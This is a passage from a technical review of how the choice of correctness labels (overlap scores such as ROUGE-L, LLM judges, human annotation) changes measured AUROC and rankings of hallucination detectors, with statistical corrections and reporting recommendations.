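Researchers who propose new detectors can reasonably reply that their methods still won when tested with other labels. Du and colleagues found that HaloScope stayed first when they replaced BLEURT labels with ROUGE-L. Zhang, Guo and colleagues' method beat both rivals in five of six comparisons with alternative labels, and Fang and colleagues also concluded that their method held up.

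Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Shaking to Reveal*, make the same argument for a detector called Sample-Specific Prompting (SSP). SSP adds a short text after the model's answer to disturb the hidden states and measures how much they change, on the theory that they change more for true answers. For the main labels, DeepSeek-V3 rates how similar each answer is to the reference, and answers rated above 0.5 count as correct. Luo and colleagues report that their results also hold with ROUGE and BLEURT labels.

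These checks are useful evidence about which method performs best, the claim the authors most want to defend. They are much weaker evidence for the order of the other methods or the size of an AUROC. Changing the labels reordered HaloScope's competitors on TruthfulQA and moved an AUROC in Zhang, Guo and colleagues' check by 13 points.

Even the winner needs a closer look than an average provides. SSP has the best average for both answering models under the DeepSeek labels, but it comes first in only five of the eight individual comparisons:

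| Model and dataset | SSP | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 73.4% | 68.7% (trained probe) |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 79.1% | 78.5% (semantic entropy) |
| Llama, CoQA | 75.0% | 78.7% (SelfCheckGPT) |
| Llama, TyDi QA | 74.0% | 76.7% (self-evaluation) |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 72.0% | 70.6% (trained probe) |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 74.0% | 73.1% (EarlyDetec, a trained detector) |
| Qwen, CoQA | 72.4% | 74.2% (SelfCheckGPT) |
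| Qwen, TyDi QA | 72.4% | 69.7% (trained probe) |

Three of SSP's five wins are by less than 1.5 points, and changing the labels can easily change the gap between two detectors by more than that. Even in the mildest case from Janiak and colleagues, Llama with five examples, switching from ROUGE to the judge on NQ-Open lowered effective rank's score by 8 points and semantic entropy's by less than 1. SSP's lead of almost 5 points with Llama on TruthfulQA is safer, but it might not survive a shift of that size either.

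Newly proposed detectors keep their lead under a different labelling rule more often than the winners in *The Illusion of Progress* do, for several possible reasons. A new detector may be better by a wide margin. Researchers may also compare it with only a few rivals in the robustness check, as Zhang, Guo and colleagues did with two. If the detector learns from correctness labels, they may retrain it for each new rule, which lets it adapt to that rule's mistakes. The six detectors in *The Illusion of Progress* don't learn from such labels, so they can't adapt.

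HaloScope came first in its own paper, but when Luo and colleagues compared 13 detectors, its average ranked eighth with Llama and sixth with Qwen. The labels are only one possible reason for the drop, since the answering models and competing methods also changed, and Luo and colleagues were promoting their own method.

There is also an encouraging sign for judge labels. Luo and colleagues and Janiak and colleagues both tested semantic entropy, perplexity and EigenScore on TriviaQA with closely related Llama models, but used different judges and sampling settings. Their AUROCs were:

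| Labels | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Luo and colleagues | 0.785 | 0.766 | 0.708 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Janiak and colleagues | 0.832 | 0.789 | 0.734 |
| ROUGE-L, Janiak and colleagues | 0.769 | 0.733 | 0.752 |

Both judges rank the three detectors in the same order, whereas ROUGE ranks EigenScore above perplexity. This comparison covers only one dataset and three detectors, but it suggests that different judges can produce the same ranking even when AUROCs differ by several points between them.

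### Detectors trained on faulty labels

Wrong labels can do more damage when a detector also learns from them. In the earlier example of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, half of each group is long, and the label rule's only mistakes come from marking every long answer incorrect. A probe that learns this rule perfectly will flag all 50 incorrect answers and the 25 long correct ones.

If the test labels come from the same rule, the probe's AUROC is a perfect 1. Against the true labels, the probe still does better than chance, but its AUROC is only 0.75 because an incorrect answer outscores the short correct answers and ties with the long correct ones.

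Santilli and colleagues trained probes on two sets of labels, one from a Qwen2.5-72B judge and one from ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 0.5. Each probe read the hidden state at the answer's last token. The probes were among the detectors whose relative performance changed most with the test labels, as one would expect if they had partly learned their labeller's biases. Recall doesn't penalise extra words, so the probes trained on ROUGE-L recall were probably less likely to learn to rely on answer length than probes trained on ROUGE-L F1 would be. They could still learn to reject answers that use a synonym.

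Judge labels carry this risk too. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same language model in both the judge and the detector could link their errors and inflate the detector's score. A trained detector can also learn a judge's mistakes from its training examples. SSP learns from 100 labelled answers, so a consistent mistake by its judge, DeepSeek-V3, could affect both training and testing.

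Testing on a different dataset doesn't necessarily reveal the problem. Luo and colleagues trained SSP on TriviaQA and tested it on TyDi QA, where its AUROC was 73.89%, compared with 67.06% for a trained probe. This is good evidence that SSP can handle new questions, but if the same labeller marks both datasets, a detector that has learned the labeller's mistakes can carry them over. A fairer test would keep the trained detector fixed and score it against human labels, or at least against labels from a source it didn't learn from.

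## Which labels are more reliable, and when is overlap good enough?

For free-form answers from chat models, the most reliable automatic labels usually come from an LLM judge that is given the reference answer and instructions that match the intended criterion. With the wrong instructions, even a strong model can label answers worse than ROUGE-L does. Overlap scores can be good enough for answers of a few words. Some tasks need neither method because a program can check the answer exactly.

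### The same judges with two criteria

Valjakka and colleagues had seven language models judge their 900 human-labelled answers under different prompts. In the faithfulness prompt, they defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or doesn't support, and they told the judge not to use outside knowledge. In the factual-correctness prompt, they told the judge to count a detail missing from the reference as a hallucination only if it is false. They also gave the judge a decision tree of five yes-or-no questions in this prompt, starting with whether the answer matches the reference.

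The table shows each judge's kappa with the human labels, which follow the factual-correctness criterion. The three figures in each cell are for answers from Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, in that order.

| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Factual-correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31, 0.24, 0.02 | 0.78, 0.77, 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53, 0.50, 0.19 | 0.76, 0.77, 0.63 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.54, 0.59, 0.39 | 0.66, 0.69, 0.60 |
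| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71, 0.74, 0.69 | 0.76, 0.76, 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.57, 0.46, 0.38 | 0.59, 0.62, 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31, 0.38, 0.21 | 0.48, 0.61, 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37, 0.23, 0.28 | 0.30, 0.47, 0.22 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 accepted only 3 of Mistral's 300 answers, although the annotator accepted 147. GPT-5.4 was mostly following the prompt, since nearly every chat answer contains something that a reference of a few words doesn't support. But its labels matched human judgments less well than those from tuned ROUGE-L, which had kappas of 0.40 to 0.48 on the same answers.

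Claude Opus 4.7 evidently applied the same faithfulness prompt more leniently, so changing the prompt made little difference. The contrast between these two large models suggests that a more capable judge won't necessarily apply the criterion the researcher intended.

Llama-3-8B did worse with the factual-correctness prompt on two of the three sets of answers. On Mistral's answers, it missed 117 of 153 hallucinations. All seven judges had passed a test of six simple cases, so Llama could follow the rule when the facts were easy. It may have failed on real answers because the prompt requires the judge to recognise false names and dates that the reference doesn't mention, and a small model may lack the knowledge to do so.

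The two prompts also differ in length and structure. To separate these effects, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short factual-correctness prompt and a faithfulness prompt with a decision tree, then ran all four versions with GPT-5-mini. These are the kappas for all 900 answers together:

| Criterion | Short prompt | Prompt with decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
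| Factual correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from changing the definition of a hallucination. Adding rules for unusual cases to the prompt brought no consistent gain.

The low kappas show how poorly faithfulness judgments substitute for factual-correctness labels. They don't show that the judges were careless with the faithfulness prompt, because Valjakka and colleagues had no human faithfulness labels to compare their answers with. If label errors were independent of a detector's scores, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of about 0.64 with GPT-5.4's labels from the faithfulness prompt, 0.72 with its labels from the factual-correctness prompt, and 0.65 with labels from tuned ROUGE-L.

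### Removing the extra detail

Valjakka and colleagues also tested whether added detail causes the faithfulness prompt to fail correct answers. GPT-5-mini judged the 138 accepted answers described earlier, first in full and then shortened. It wrongly failed 73 of the full answers (53%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23%). Shortening changed the label from incorrect to correct for 45 answers and from correct to incorrect for 4.

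Deleting detail also shortens an answer, so the test can't fully separate the effect of content from the effect of length. And 28 answers failed both times, so added material is not the only cause of failure.

Even with the better prompt, the judges make more errors on longer answers. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the main annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. However, GPT-5-mini wrongly failed 58 answers and wrongly passed 66, so the effects of its errors on a length-sensitive detector may partly cancel out. By contrast, ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 makes nearly all its mistakes in one direction on long answers.

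On the answers that don't stop mid-text, these three judges reached kappas of 0.79 to 0.81 with the main annotator, close to the second annotator's 0.83.

### Judges that only match answers

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave judges a narrower task. The judge sees the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decides only whether the two answers match.

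They first tested this on difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics dataset whose answers a program can verify. They measured agreement using Scott's pi, a close relative of Cohen's kappa. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.98 when it had the reference answer and 0.72 when it had to judge correctness without it. Qwen3 with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference, well above the much larger DeepSeek-V3 without it.

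They then graded answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two sets of exam-style questions, by hand. The graders used web searches and calculators and spent more than a minute on each answer. When given the reference answer, recent DeepSeek and Llama models agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini graded without it, over 80% of their mistakes were wrong answers they accepted as correct.

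These results are better than those of Valjakka and colleagues, probably because the task is easier. Recognising "Paris" in an answer takes less knowledge than checking every other claim in it. Chandak and colleagues also removed more than half of the questions, keeping only those that were clear without multiple-choice options and had a single correct answer. Their results therefore provide little evidence about ambiguous questions or incomplete reference lists.

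*DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) used datasets closer to those in detector tests. Three graduate students labelled answers from four models, and the researchers compared the majority label with several automatic ones. Their framework, also called DAFE, uses two judges and adds a third only if they disagree. The table shows the range of kappas across the four answering models. For single judges, the range also covers five different judges.

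| Label source | AmbigQA, HotpotQA and NQ-Open | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contains a reference | 0.37–0.61 | 0.28–0.47 |
| BERTScore, threshold 0.5 | 0.22–0.50 | 0.24–0.56 |
| One LLM judge | 0.73–0.97 | 0.30–0.76 |
| Two judges and a tiebreaker | 0.91–0.99 | 0.68–0.85 |

Kappa is lower on TriviaQA partly because the models got most of those questions right, so a few labeling mistakes reduce it considerably. DAFE skips many of the calls to the third judge but always gives the same label as a majority vote of all three, because the third can't change the result when the first two agree.

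A metric with a good average score may not give good labels on a new task. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of hallucination metric with human labels on five sets of dialogue and question-answering data. GPT-4 had the best average, but on two of the dialogue sets it did worse than Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue.

### Objections to judges

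One objection is that a judge's verdicts depend on the model and the prompt, and sometimes on chance, since a language model may give a different answer when asked again. When Valjakka and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini a second time with the same factual-correctness prompt, its kappa on Llama's answers rose from 0.76 to 0.81 but barely changed on the other two sets.

A company can also update or withdraw the model behind a judge, which makes old results hard to reproduce. Chandak and colleagues reply that researchers can now use judges with downloadable weights. They also set the temperature to zero so the judge always picks its most probable next token, which removes most of the randomness.

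A more serious problem is the shared bias between judge and detector described earlier. Santilli and colleagues suggest that it could also arise through writing style or vocabulary, for example if the detector asks a model to state its confidence. They add that good judges make relatively few errors, which limits the damage. Chandak and colleagues found no sign that judges favoured their own models' answers, but a judge that favours no model can still make the same mistakes as a detector. Using a judge from a different model family than the detector reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

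Judges also need more computation than counting words, which Santilli and colleagues consider a real obstacle for researchers with few resources. But Chandak and colleagues found that matching added only a little to the cost of generating the answers. The relative cost should often be even smaller in detector tests, because a method such as semantic entropy needs perhaps ten extra answers per question, while the label needs one call to a judge.

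Chandak and colleagues did not test whether the judge would wrongly accept vague answers or lists of guesses. This gap matters more for a model trained to score well with the judge than for an ordinary model.

### Averaging over several judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose using several judges and prompts to reduce the variation. They compute a detector's AUROC separately with each judge's labels, then average the results. Letting the judges vote on each answer would instead produce one set of labels and one AUROC. Comparing the judges' separate AUROCs also shows how much the result depends on the judge.

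Using four judges instead of one roughly halved the standard deviation of up to 0.04 mentioned earlier. This would be expected if the judges' variations were independent, because the standard deviation of an average then falls with the square root of the number of judges. Beyond about ten calls, adding judges helped little.

Averaging across judges can't remove a mistake they all make. If every judge tends to accept long, confident, wrong answers, averaging their AUROCs reduces random variation but leaves that bias in place. Detecting it still requires a human-labelled sample.

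Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest using disagreement among the judges to find faulty questions or reference answers and exclude them from the test.

### Tasks that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is correct. Ielanskyi and colleagues used BigCodeBench, where unit tests run the generated Python code and check its behaviour, and COLLIE, where a program checks whether a text meets stated constraints. These labels don't depend on a threshold or a judge's interpretation, although unit tests can still miss a bug.

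COLLIE also shows how badly comparison with a reference can work, because a correct answer can meet the same constraints as the reference but have entirely different content. In Ielanskyi and colleagues' test, only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, produced detector rankings that correlated with the ranking from exact checks.

The drawback of exact checks is that detectors perform differently on different tasks. EigenScore and the probability of the whole answer did well on code, for example, but may not be the best choices for trivia questions. Exact checks give trustworthy results for the task tested, but a researcher who wants to detect false statements in prose still needs labels for prose.

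Ielanskyi and colleagues also tested detectors without labelling any answers. For instance, they shuffled words in the passage that accompanies a question and checked whether the detector's score rose with the amount of shuffling. This avoids label errors, but it measures whether the score responds to damaged input, and a model can still answer correctly from a damaged passage.

### Correcting accuracy with a human-labelled sample

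A researcher who knows how often a label rule is wrong can correct the accuracy calculated from its labels. The standard method is the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this estimator to LLM judges, and the estimator works the same way for overlap labels.

Let θ be the model's true accuracy and m the accuracy according to the rule. Let q₁ be the share of correct answers that the rule passes, and q₀ the share of incorrect answers that it fails. The rule passes some correct answers and some incorrect ones, so

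m = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (m + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a rule passes 44% of 10,000 answers. The researcher draws 200 of them at random and has people label them:

| | People say correct | People say incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Rule says correct | 72 | 8 |
| Rule says incorrect | 48 | 72 |

The rule passes 72 of 120 correct answers, so q₁ = 0.60, and fails 72 of 80 incorrect ones, so q₀ = 0.90. The corrected accuracy is (0.44 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.34/0.50 = 0.68.

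People accepted only 60% of the sample, however. The estimate is higher because the rule passes 44% of the full set but only 40% of the sample. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides this gap of 4 percentage points, which may be due to chance, by 0.50, so the estimate rises by 8 percentage points.

Prediction-powered inference uses the gap more cautiously. It starts from the human result h and adds an adjustment based on the rule's accuracy in the sample, mₛ:

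θ = h + λ(m − mₛ)

The original version sets λ to 1. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. Here that value is about 0.5, which is the share of correct answers among those the rule passes (0.90) minus the share among those it fails (0.40). The estimate is then 0.60 + 0.5 · 0.04 = 0.62. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares PPI++ with Rogan–Gladen.

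| Method | Estimated accuracy | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Label rule, uncorrected | 44% | 0.5 points, ignoring its bias |
| Human sample alone | 60% | 3.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 68% | 6 points |
| PPI++ | 62% | 3 points |

All three corrected estimates show that the uncorrected figure is much too low. In this example, PPI++ gives the same precision as labelling about 67 more answers by hand, while Rogan–Gladen is less precise than using the human labels alone.

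*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that Rogan–Gladen also lets a researcher reuse q₁ and q₀ for other answering models, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. PPI++ needs human labels for each model. But the error rates of overlap rules clearly differ between models, so rates measured on Llama's answers would correct Mistral's accuracy by too little.

The correction also becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ is close to 1. In the sample that Janiak and colleagues selected for conflicts, ROUGE-L passed 23% of the correct answers and failed 96% of the incorrect ones, so the denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is only 0.19. A one-point change in ROUGE-L's pass rate would therefore move the corrected accuracy by more than five points, compared with about 1.3 points using the LLM judge's error rates on the same sample.

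### Why the same correction fails for AUROC

A similar correction exists for AUROC if the label errors are independent of the detector's scores. In the example above, 90% of the rule's "correct" labels and 60% of its "incorrect" labels are right. These error rates halve the AUROC's distance from 0.5, so a measured AUROC of 0.65 corresponds to a true AUROC of 0.80.

With a shared bias, this correction can make the result worse. In the earlier example, a detector that measures only length had a true AUROC of 0.50 but a measured AUROC of 0.83 under a rule that marked every long answer wrong. The correction assumes independent errors, which at that rule's error rates would shrink the AUROC's distance from 0.5 by a third. Reversing that shrinkage gives 0.5 + 0.333/0.667 = 1.0, a perfect score for a detector that does no better than chance.

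Accuracy depends only on the number of errors of each kind. AUROC also depends on which answers are mislabelled and how the detector scores them, and q₁ and q₀ don't measure either.

The human-labelled sample can still help if the researcher calculates the detector's AUROC on it directly. With 120 correct and 80 incorrect answers and a true AUROC of 0.80, the estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.03, which is too large to separate two similar detectors but small enough to detect a score inflated by 0.2. A researcher could also adapt prediction-powered inference by calculating the AUROC on the sample once with human labels and once with automatic labels, then adjusting the full dataset's AUROC by the difference. This doesn't assume independent errors, because it measures how the labels affect that particular detector, but it has to be repeated for every detector.

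### When overlap is good enough

Overlap scores cost almost nothing to compute and give the same result every time if the software and settings stay the same, so a student without access to a capable judge can reproduce an evaluation exactly. No company can change the scores by updating a model, and they aren't affected by the mistakes a language model would make as a judge.

Their labels are most trustworthy in the following situations:

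- The answers are only a few words long, like those in Kuhn and colleagues' check on TriviaQA.
- The reference list covers nearly every acceptable answer, as it can for yes-or-no questions or questions with a fixed set of options.
- The answers are single sentences without lists of guesses, and the rule uses ROUGE-L recall. Santilli and colleagues recommend judges over recall because its lower agreement with people makes AUROC noisier and leaves more room for other shared biases.

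Example answers in the prompt make overlap labels more reliable only if the model follows them. In Janiak and colleagues' experiments, five examples made the labels good enough for Llama's answers but not for Mistral's.

A researcher can check whether the answers are short enough by counting those that reach the length limit given earlier, r(2/t − 1) words. If a substantial share do, the labels largely reflect answer length. This check needs no human labels, but it doesn't detect labelling errors caused by synonyms or by wrong answers that share words with the reference.

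Overlap can also reduce the number of calls to a judge. Badshah and Sajjad found that when an answer contained the reference, people usually accepted it. A researcher who only wants to know whether the main answer is right could accept those answers automatically and send only the rest to a judge. This wouldn't work for judging factual correctness, because an answer that contains the reference may still include a false detail.

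Forcing answers to be short makes the labels more reliable, but a detector that works on two-word answers may not work on the paragraphs people get from chat models.

### What a paper should report

Valjakka and colleagues recommend stating the criterion, writing it into the judge's prompt and checking the labels against people before using them as truth. Together with the other evidence, this suggests that a paper on detectors should report five things:

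1. The criterion: whether a correct answer must match the reference, stay within it, or contain nothing false. The human annotators should apply the same criterion, because agreement on faithfulness doesn't show that labels measure factual correctness.
2. The complete label rule. For a similarity score, this means the version, software settings, threshold and treatment of multiple references. For a judge, it means the exact model, prompt and temperature, and preferably results from more than one judge.
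3. Agreement with people on a random sample from each answering model and dataset. The four counts of right and wrong labels are more useful than kappa alone because they show which error is more common. Even with 300 doubly labelled answers, Valjakka and colleagues' 95% interval for kappa was 0.15 wide, so a much smaller sample would leave considerable uncertainty.
4. The AUROC of answer length alone, under the automatic labels and on the human sample. If length does much better under the automatic labels, they probably favour detectors that depend on length.
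5. The number of refusals and how the evaluation treats them. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues give abstentions their own label, which lets other researchers recalculate the results with a different policy. This matters most for models that often decline to answer, such as the Gemma models in Kulkarni and colleagues' study, which looked poor on a metric based on BERTScore but better according to GPT-4.
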